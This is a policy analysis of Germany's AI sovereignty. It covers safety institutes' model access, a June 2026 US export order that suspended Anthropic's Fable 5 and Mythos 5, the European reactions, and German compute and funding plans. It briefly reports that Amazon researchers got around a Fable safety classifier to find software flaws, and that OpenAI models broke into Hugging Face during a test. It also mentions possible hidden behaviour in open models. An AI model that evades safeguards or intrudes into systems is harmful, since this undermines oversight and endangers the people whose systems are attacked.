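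He also describes how dependence on voluntary access can weaken an institute. If it harshly criticizes a developer, it may lose access to the next model. The developer can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they were satisfied with the developer's response. The UK institute also accepts help from the industry. Nvidia, whose chips run most frontier models, is giving it extra computing power to test AI agents, according to trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*.

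### Official channels

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, founded in 2021, would have been an obvious place to discuss ENISA's access. Its officials produced a joint roadmap for measuring AI risks. Ministers last met there in April 2024, when they announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has not revived the council. The council could not grant access to a model, but it brought together officials who could have negotiated the terms. In 2026 the Commission had to bargain with Anthropic while the US government was changing the rules.

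The institutes also have an international network, which governments launched in November 2024. The founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and France. Germany was not a member in its own right. AISI Deutschland is supposed to join, according to Pralle and colleagues, who cite Germany's joint statements with Britain and France. In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

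Its members have tested models jointly in several languages and have also tested AI agents, partly to find out why different teams get different results. A new institute can learn established methods from this work instead of inventing its own. German experts can also make better use of British findings because they can judge how the testers reached them. But membership does not entitle Germany to test a model that an American company or the US government wants to withhold.

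The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* proposes avoiding this problem through joint work on "public interest AI", such as systems that improve cancer diagnosis, forecast extreme weather or coordinate disaster relief. The EU and the United States would pool public datasets and agree on compatible standards for them. The combined data would represent a more varied population than either side's data alone.

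Privacy law makes it hard to send patients' records across the Atlantic, so the authors recommend federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes into a shared model and returns it to the hospitals. The French-American company Owkin already uses this method for biomedical research. Federated learning reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because someone may still be able to identify patients by combining datasets. American and European rules also differ on when data count as anonymous.

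In 2023 the EU and the United States signed an administrative arrangement for such work, covering AI research in weather and climate, emergency response, health, energy grids and agriculture. The German Marshall Fund wants them to revive it if their planned dialogue on digital policy takes place. American states with good open-data programmes could also work directly with EU member states, and research alliances on the Atlantic Ocean and on rare diseases offer further opportunities to cooperate. Most of this work does not need a frontier developer's consent, though none of it would have helped the BSI test Mythos.

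## The US export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order applied to allies as well as adversaries, so a German hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence service. European leaders went to a G7 summit hoping for an exception. The department lifted the order after eighteen days.

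### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests and block any that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

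A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that US officials had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of the safeguards and used Fable to identify software flaws. The administration says Anthropic did not take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

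A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June (11:21 p.m. in Germany). It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States lost access.

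Anthropic's older models stayed online, so a German company that had tried Fable could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Few companies can have depended on Fable, which had been on the market for three days. The immediate damage was probably small, but it would have been much larger if the order had covered a model that companies had been using for a year.

That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department. The talks continued almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable.

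The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
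| 26 to 30 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | US organisations on the department's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The general public worldwide | The approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and computing power for government research. It made no comparable promise to allied governments, so the dispute left American officials with better access to its models than German officials had.

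### How export law came to cover a chatbot

Export controls are meant for goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain items abroad. Companies usually learn from published rules which items need a licence.

The department can also privately send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic named no customer and covered every foreigner.

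The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because the law defines exports broadly. If an American company shows controlled technology to a German engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Germany, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to models, so the German engineer would have needed a licensed supplier to use Fable.

The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet connections from other countries. It would have had to check every user's nationality. It said it had no reliable way to do that in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so it had to shut out Americans too.

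*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the 2018 Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get hold of an item.

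Lawyers dispute whether either ground covers the use of a model. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received neither the source code nor controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

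It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The export regulations use this word for information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify that item. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights. The case for controlling weights is stronger, because anyone who obtains them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards, whereas a developer can monitor remote users and cut off their access.

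The worldwide scope is even harder to justify, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. A customer in Frankfurt could be a front for someone in Beijing, as the government might argue, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything a hostile service might want.

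On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 Act requires, and whether it had tested competing models by the same standard. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One of the Republican signatories, Jay Obernolte, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act.

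A company that used Fable and has employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's powers. The withdrawal ended the restriction the company had challenged, so a court may never rule on whether the department exceeded its powers. German companies would benefit more from a ruling than from the withdrawal, because the department could send another letter at any time. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope of the restrictions.

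### Was there a good reason for the order?

Lutnick's first letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards.

Anthropic argued that this technique was narrow and that the flaws it uncovered were minor. It later tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the comparison is right, China already had access to the capabilities described in the Amazon report, and keeping Fable from foreigners did not deny it those capabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also says that researchers at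 CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic admits that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and it expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It therefore warns that the government's standard, if applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants Congress to create a transparent procedure based on technical facts. It says the order of 12 June did not meet those criteria.

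The order may have had another reason. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes it to concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anselm Küsters of cep, a German think tank, notes in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5* that this report came from an anonymous source and that officials had not confirmed it. If true, the report would explain why the order covered Mythos, which the public could not use anyway, but not why a new classifier for Fable did so much to end the dispute, unless Anthropic also dealt with the alleged breach privately.

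Many people suspected the order was revenge. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Trump had called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post, according to The National. But later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which suggests a wider worry about powerful models. Anthropic was still treated more harshly, because its order carried criminal penalties and OpenAI received only a request.

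The order also reversed the administration's policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's export rule for AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". A year later the department imposed a stricter limit on two models than Biden's rule had placed on any model, since that rule did not cover the use of models.

### German reactions

Few people in Germany defended the order. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, who heads the Cyber Intelligence Institute in Frankfurt, agreed that people had got around such safeguards before, including for cyberattacks. But he told Deutschlandfunk that the lack of technical details made him doubt the official reason. The treatment of allies struck him most. He said the United States had never before applied export controls directly to a commercial language model, or treated all non-Americans alike in this way.

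Moritz Metz, who hosts Deutschlandfunk's podcast on AI, found the decision "plausible" because the US government would not want Chinese companies to use Fable for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. The danger is real, but it applies to any strong model that foreigners can use, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump either. He told Politico that Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising how good its models were at finding security flaws. Anthropic had spent two months warning of what Mythos could do, which made it harder for the company to argue in June that officials were overreacting, even though Fable had safeguards that Mythos lacked.

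Küsters called the technical justification "flimsy" and said that a standard applied to only one company was a political tool, but he thought it too early to conclude that the government was punishing Anthropic. He mainly feared that companies would turn to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Their weights are public, so a company can run them on its own computers and no government can switch them off. But they may contain censorship or hidden behaviour that users cannot detect.

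The industry associations were more concerned with dependence than with the reasons for the order. Ralf Wintergerst, the president of Bitkom, said on 15 June that Germany and the EU depended on the US government's goodwill for access to the strongest models, according to junge Welt's *US-Sperre für KI-Software*. The internet industry association eco was worried about security. Its board member Norbert Pohlmann said in *Anthropic Embargo* (2026) that powerful models help defenders analyse vulnerabilities and detect attacks sooner. The order was meant to keep hacking tools from hostile states, but it could also make it harder for German companies to defend themselves against those states.

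It-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* reports that Peter Ganten of the Open Source Business Alliance wanted Europe to use open-source models, which no outside order can disable. This works for a model that a company has already downloaded, but the company still needs enough computing power to run it. Sascha Böhr, the head of the Koblenz AI firm nuwacom, asked for more public money for European models, which is also in his own industry's interest. He also proposed that public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure immediately check where they depend on foreign AI. That would cost far less than building a frontier model, and it would help even if Europe never built one.

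Politicians elsewhere in Europe reacted more sharply. Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, said that Europe could not accept being an open market for technology that others controlled. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were trying out. The order affected Britain despite its close relations with Anthropic and Washington.

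### The G7 summit at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes Germany and the United States, met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. Europeans were expected to avoid the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and to ask for access to American models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that at the opening dinner, delegates talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about an exemption for "trusted partners". A trusted partner would be able to use American models otherwise closed to foreigners.

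The diplomats appealed to American rivalry with China. One source argued that if the United States did not want China to catch up with Western technology, it should exchange innovations with trusted partners. G7 countries could then use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

At a working lunch on 17 June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that safe access to the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europeans and Americans, because they used each other's technology and their financial systems were interconnected. No European bank had access to Mythos at the time, and an attack on a large European bank could quickly cause losses in New York. She also described Europe as a leading market for industrial AI, and wrote on X that the EU and the United States together made up 70 percent of the world market, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation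 into Focus*.

Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly, and did not attack the order. Her response was tactful, but it also fitted the EU's approach in the AI Act.

Merz said that he hoped to coordinate closely with the American government, since every country should be able to benefit from such technologies. He added that Europe had to catch up. By "every country" he presumably meant allies, since the diplomats were discussing allies and no American administration would agree to include China.

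President Emmanuel Macron, the host, invited 12 technology executives and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately. He too avoided a public fight. Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had "always trusted President Trump" because the two men spoke frankly. At the lunch, Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the executives and leaders discussed regulation and AI infrastructure. Negotiators in Washington were already discussing Amodei's most pressing request, the return of his models.

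The summit produced no agreement on access. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the joint statement assigned finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), citing another outlet's report, had said the day before that the administration would refuse its allies access. The German government's account, *A strong sign of unity* (2026), mentions an agreement to cooperate more closely on AI but gives no terms.

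### What became of the trusted partners

The diplomats had left open whether trusted partners would be countries or companies. If Germany qualified as a country, its cybersecurity agency and hospitals could use the models, but Washington would want assurances about how Germany prevented misuse. If Washington instead chose individual companies, it could admit one German manufacturer and refuse its competitor, giving both a reason to stay on good terms with the American government.

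Nine days after the summit, Lutnick granted access to "certain trusted partners", all of them American. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The grant covered foreigners only if they worked for one of these organisations or for Anthropic.

The US government withdrew the order on 30 June, ending the ban from which trusted partners were supposed to be exempt. Germans could use Fable again without any special status. They still needed an invitation from Anthropic to use Mythos, and Anthropic was coordinating its invitations with the US government. Anthropic planned to admit 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

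In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on technology, expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that European laws were not up for negotiation. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI, while the United States was restricting their access to American AI.

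Trump showed little sympathy for the European position. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios, and warned that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". On this view, Europeans lack access because they failed to build their own models. This does not explain why allies should be unable to buy models that Americans can buy, though it may be a fair criticism of European industry.

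By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approved companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because a company may follow a government request without needing formal approval. For a German applicant, an informal system is harder to navigate than a licence requirement because it has no published criteria and no decision to appeal against.

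It is unclear whether the G7 governments pursued a formal scheme after the summer. Europeans obtained access case by case, as ENISA did with Mythos 5. The BSI would have been an obvious candidate for trusted status, but it had still not tested Mythos in late October, so any scheme that existed by then was not yet helping Germany much.

### What the order changed in German policy

The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, gave the fullest German response at GITEX AI Europe, a technology conference in Berlin on 30 June and 1 July. According to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, he described engineers, founders and researchers across Europe arriving at work to find the door locked. He said that, whatever one thought of the American decision, it showed that someone else could switch off the technology the German economy runs on.

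Wildberger exaggerated a little. He spoke of users outside the American market losing access, but Americans lost it too, and the economy did not yet depend on a model that was three days old. These details do not affect his conclusion that Europe should have powerful models of its own and the ability to train and operate them. He also rejected isolation and said the problem was one-sided dependence.

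Much of Wildberger's response to the order predated it. He mentioned more data centres, a shared digital infrastructure for the German state, a digital wallet planned for January 2027 and the new AI safety institute, which the government had approved four days before Lutnick's letter. When he opened the Berlin summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, he had promised that Europeans would shape their digital future together (*Eröffnungsrede beim Gipfel zur Europäischen Digitalen Souveränität*, Wildberger 2025). The Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package, with plans for chips, data centres, cloud services and AI, on 3 June 2026, and Bitkom (2026) welcomed it the same day.

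Fortune (2026) reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands had removed Microsoft products from public-sector infrastructure before the order, and that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one. The Parliament was concerned about personal data. Anthropic's shutdown added the worry that a service might stop.

Some sovereignty initiatives followed the order, but the dates alone do not show that it caused them. France and Germany agreed on a common definition of digital sovereignty a few days before Wildberger's speech. Two governments rarely settle such a definition in two weeks, so they had probably been working on it for some time. On 2 July, *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026) called digital sovereignty a central condition for Germany's ability to compete and act. Plattner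 heads the BSI.

The order clearly changed how ministers argued, because they could now cite a real case when they warned of a sudden cut-off. In late July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Wildberger again called for faster progress towards self-sufficiency in AI, partly because foreign suppliers could restrict access at short notice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* quotes him as saying that it was "five minutes to midnight". The AI task force made a similar argument about dependence when it presented its plans in November.

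No German law or spending decision is known to have resulted from the order itself. A good test of its influence would be whether public AI contracts now require a tested replacement in case the main model becomes unavailable. Such a clause would respond directly to what happened in June, whereas the government would have planned a new data centre anyway.

At the opening of the IFA electronics fair on 4 September, Wildberger defined sovereignty as freedom of choice, including the ability to change suppliers and to say no (Bundesregierung, 2026). A German company that keeps an OpenAI model in reserve has some of this freedom and could have kept working if it had lost Fable in June. But OpenAI and Google are also American companies, and the Commerce Department could send them the same letter.

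## Public money, computing power and home-grown models

The German government wants a choice of suppliers, and it also wants models and data centres that no foreign government can switch off. Its AI task force presented a plan for this on 2 November 2026, at the government's digital summit in Berlin. The plan has ambitious targets, but Germany spends little on AI compared with American companies, and most of its projects need American chips.

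### The plan for an "AI nation"

According to a dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung (2026), the task force thinks Germany starts from a strong position, especially in research, but gives the government twelve to eighteen months to start narrowing the gap with the United States and China. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary on netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) is sceptical of this deadline, arguing that nobody can know it so exactly because the gap also depends on what American and Chinese developers do next.

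The plan contains 18 measures involving several ministries. *KI-Torschlusspanik*, another netzpolitik.org article, lists the plan's six themes as society, safety, applications, infrastructure, frontier AI and talent. mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026) reports that the task force began work on 2 July by recording what the ministries were already doing, then looked for gaps. State secretaries will meet at least quarterly to check progress.

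| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Companies | 80 percent of large ones and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones use AI |
| Federal authorities | 90 percent have at least one AI application in productive use |
| Economy | More than 10 percent of output is "AI-based" |
| Start-ups | Three times as many AI start-ups |
| Data centres | AI capacity grows by 300 percent compared with 2025, which means that it quadruples |

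Some of these targets are easier to meet than they look. In September, Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reported that 57 percent of companies already used AI, almost three times as many as two years before. Nearly all German companies are small or medium-sized, so by this count Germany may have reached the 55 percent target four years early, though official statistics may count differently. A company that uses a chatbot to write emails counts as much as one that has rebuilt its production around AI, and nine out of ten companies told Bitkom that they were only at the beginning with AI.

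The task force's target for federal authorities has a similar weakness, because an authority can meet it with a single tool, such as one that summarises long documents. This is much less than Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the digital ministry, called for at the summit. According to *KI-Torschlusspanik*, he said the administration should "charge" its processes with AI to 90 percent.

The goal for the economy predates the task force, since it already appears in Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap*, part of the government's research strategy. It is also harder to measure. If a carmaker uses AI to inspect its paintwork, statisticians would have to decide whether to count the whole car as "AI-based" output or only the inspection. The goal for start-ups has apparently become more modest. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a summary of the same strategy,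 gave the earlier goal as quadrupling their number between 2025 and 2030.

### Two aims for frontier AI

The task force wants Germany to secure access to the world's leading frontier models and to strengthen European alternatives. Access is more urgent, because no European alternative will match the best American models within eighteen months.

In July, the digital ministry had already called access to especially powerful models a "fundamental strategic factor". Its spokesman wanted European companies and security authorities to have reliable access to them, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026). He also announced that Germany had agreed to work with the British AI safety institute, partly to exchange experience with such models. This cooperation does not in itself give Germany access to the models.

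Germany thus aims for access but has little to guarantee it. After the cut-off in June, a guarantee would have to bind the US government as well as the developer, which an ordinary commercial contract cannot do. Germany's market, industrial data and testers give American companies reasons to stay but do not oblige them to.

The second aim is to have European alternatives, so the task force wants closer cooperation with France and Canada. The research strategy sets a more specific milestone of at least three European frontier laboratories developing their own models by 2028. Europe already has Mistral in Paris. Henrich reports in *Gipfel zu digitaler Souveränität* that German and French leaders presented 18 AI partnerships in November 2025, including one between Mistral and the German software company SAP. The defence company Helsing also planned to use more French AI.

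### Who owns the German projects

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, once seemed the German company most likely to become a frontier laboratory. It was one of the two developers that Germany and France tried to protect from binding rules in 2023. The Canadian developer Cohere has since bought it, according to *KI-Torschlusspanik*, which describes the purchase as part of a German-Canadian "Sovereign Technology Alliance" intended to strengthen "sovereign AI capabilities".

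The sale to a Canadian owner gives German authorities a larger supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, which makes Germany less dependent on the United States but does not give it control. The sale therefore helps sovereignty if that means having several suppliers in different countries, but harms it if it means that Europeans make the decisions.

SOOFI is a more German project but a much smaller one. Its researchers and start-ups want to build an open-source language model that anyone can download and run. The economics ministry is funding it with about €20 million, which also has to cover researchers' pay. ATHENE, a German research centre for cybersecurity, has estimated that training one large general model costs between €30 million and several hundred million. SOOFI's budget is below that range. It can produce a useful model, but not one that competes with the latest from Anthropic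 or OpenAI.

SOOFI's developers planned to get their computing power from the industrial AI cloud that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced in November 2025. This data centre in Munich cost around €1 billion and was designed for up to 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Telekom operates it, and the German state holds more than a quarter of Telekom's shares.

In October 2026 the economics and research ministries also signed a letter of intent with Nvidia. They want to develop AI models for industry together with large companies, the *Mittelstand* and research institutes, according to taz's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung*. The government says this will secure Germany's "technological sovereignty".

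Markus Beckedahl, a digital rights campaigner, thinks it will do the opposite. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, Beckedahl (2026) calls €300 million for graphics cards the government's present to Nvidia. The company in turn invests in German start-ups and draws them into its ecosystem of products. He has a point, because software written for Nvidia's chips can be expensive to move to another maker's. But German companies would have needed Nvidia's chips anyway, and no European manufacturer sells a comparable one.

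The EU's largest computing project is its planned "gigafactories", data centres for training very large models. The European Commission's *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent* (2025), which aims to make Europe a leading "AI continent", provides for up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission wants to raise €20 billion for them in public and private money.

The *Deutschland-Stack* is a set of shared digital components for German public authorities, including cloud services and AI. In its coalition agreement, the coalition promises that the stack will be "sovereign" and work with systems elsewhere in Europe. The coalition also wants to check whether European suppliers already have suitable products, and to exclude suppliers it does not trust.

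| Project | Who controls it | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Cohere, a Canadian company | The owner, and the chips |
| SOOFI | German research institutes and companies | The chips |
| Industrial AI cloud in Munich | Deutsche Telekom | Nvidia's chips and much of the software that runs them |
| Letter of intent on industrial models | Two German ministries and Nvidia | Nvidia as the technical partner |
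| EU gigafactories | European consortia, with public support | Almost certainly the chips |
| *Deutschland-Stack* | German public authorities | Depends on which suppliers they choose |

### Private money in America

ATHENE estimates that Americans invest several hundred billion euros a year in AI research, development and infrastructure, mainly from the private sector. China invests somewhat less, and France is among the countries quickly increasing their investment.

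German public spending on AI is far smaller. Only 0.15 percent of the federal core budget has a recognisable connection to AI, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that taz cites. That is around €800 million out of somewhat more than €500 billion. The true figure is higher, since the government pays for many digital projects from a special fund outside the core budget. The German figure also leaves out private investment. But even five times as much government spending would be only about one percent of the American total.

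At the German government's investor summit in October, Amazon promised to invest €16 billion in the country in the following year. Beckedahl calls this a sham, because Amazon has been spending almost as much in Germany every year and the sum covers the running costs of its existing business. If he is right, the promise is little evidence of new AI capacity. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion worldwide that year, much of it in data centres.

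Data centre capacity, which operators measure by the electrical power their computers can draw, gives a fairer comparison because it includes public and private sites.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Around €800 million a year in the federal core budget, plus special funds and private money | Several hundred billion euros a year, mostly private |
| Capacity of all data centres | About 3 gigawatts in 2025 | About 48 gigawatts in 2024 |
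| Government's role | Grants, research projects, public orders | Faster permits, fewer rules, support for exports |

The capacity figures are industry estimates. By those estimates, the United States has about four times as much data-centre capacity per person as Germany, and its population is also about four times as large. American data centres also serve customers abroad, including many in Germany.

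The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was meant to help American companies build faster. Trump signed an executive order the same day to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". Groups of companies can propose complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models, security and finished applications. The Commerce Department selects packages, and federal agencies can support them with loans and guarantees.

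A complete package would appeal to a German city that wants AI in its offices but has few technicians. It would also place every layer under the control of companies that answer to one foreign government. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 weakened the case for such a package. Germany's own projects combine American chips with a German operator and sometimes an open model, which takes more work but makes it easier to replace one part.

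*Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* (Henrich, 2026) cites a study for the European Parliament, which estimates that the EU pays American technology companies about €264 billion a year. If European buyers moved one percent of this to European suppliers, those suppliers would receive more than €2.6 billion a year, over 100 times what the German government gives SOOFI in total. The potential size of this shift is the main argument for using public orders, which do not require new subsidies.

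### How much computing power a frontier model needs

In a report available from the digital ministry, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer calculated how much computing power Germany would need by the end of 2028. They give figures for three levels of ambition and count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, an older model often used for comparison.

| Ambition | Computing power | Electrical capacity |
|---|---|---|
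| Use AI in some areas | 850,000 H100 equivalents | 0.8 GW |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW |
| Use AI in all areas and train German frontier models | 6 million | 5.9 GW |

Most of this power is for using AI. Training frontier models adds 2.5 gigawatts, less than moving from partial to general use adds. So a government that gave up on its own frontier models would still need many more data centres.

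If one Blackwell chip does the work of two or three H100s, the 10,000 chips planned for Munich are equivalent to 20,000 to 30,000 H100s. That is around 3 percent of what Fox and colleagues think Germany needs for the lowest level. Frontier training in Germany would require an additional 2.6 million H100 equivalents, and all five European gigafactories together, filled with chips of the Blackwell generation, would provide about half of that. Newer chips will improve these ratios, although American laboratories will be buying them too.

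The government's target also falls short. A strategy published by the Bundestag aims to at least double Germany's data centre capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing. Quadrupling would reach 5.9 gigawatts only if Germany had almost 1.5 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2025. Industry estimates for that year are closer to half a gigawatt, so quadrupling would yield around two. That is enough for the first level, but the second requires more than that by 2028.

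Even this expansion raises environmental concerns. taz expected the Bundestag to pass an energy efficiency law that would considerably weaken the requirements for data centres. Benjamin Stephan of Greenpeace objects that making the chips uses electricity and water and produces emissions before a data centre even starts running.

### Chase the frontier or specialise?

Merz told the digital summit that Germany and Europe also wanted to develop frontier models. Wildberger, who had already called for home-grown AI, said that the greatest risk was moving too slowly, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* (2026).

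Björn Ommer thinks Germany should build the infrastructure for physical and industrial AI, such as robots and systems that control factories. He leads a comparatively small research group at the University of Munich that helped to develop the image generator Stable Diffusion. He says that chasing the largest language models and retraining them on one's own data does not bring sovereignty. He also points out that frontier language models take far more resources to train and use than models for other kinds of data.

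Ommer's proposal suits German strengths. German machine makers have factory data that OpenAI cannot copy from the internet, and their customers already trust them with expensive equipment. taz reports that a lack of venture capital and data hinders Germany from competing on general language models. American companies have trained their models on enormous collections of data, partly in a legal grey area.

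The weakness in his proposal is that specialised AI may come to depend on general models. A robot that follows spoken instructions needs to understand language, and developers often build this ability on a large general model. If the best industrial AI of 2030 is an American model with some German factory data added, Germany will still depend on the United States despite having specialised. Specialised models also do little for the BSI, which needs the strongest general models to find out what attackers can do with them.

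The government has not really chosen between the two. Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026) describes Merz's "double strategy" as industrial models in the short term alongside research into future models, for instance in physical AI. Leisegang describes a different double strategy, in which American frontier models serve as a bridge until German and European language models can compete with them. The task force wants "AI made in Germany" to succeed mainly through highly specialised models, and it looks to partners in France and Canada for frontier alternatives. The government's stated plans are therefore closer to Ommer's position than the chancellor's speech suggests.

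Ommer was a member of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, an expert commission at the economics ministry, along with people from Telekom, SAP and Siemens. The commission considers a sovereign AI infrastructure necessary and achievable in the medium term, but wants Germany to build it step by step, according to actual demand. It also insists on competitive technology and attractive prices. Building to match demand would avoid empty data centres, but it could also mean that Germany never has enough spare capacity to attempt a frontier model.

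Stefan Heumann, who heads Agora Digitale Transformation, suggests a third use for public money. He would fund public-interest work that large technology companies neglect, such as open models and AI for public administration or health care, where the data are sensitive. A federal budget can make a difference there because no one else is spending a hundred times as much.

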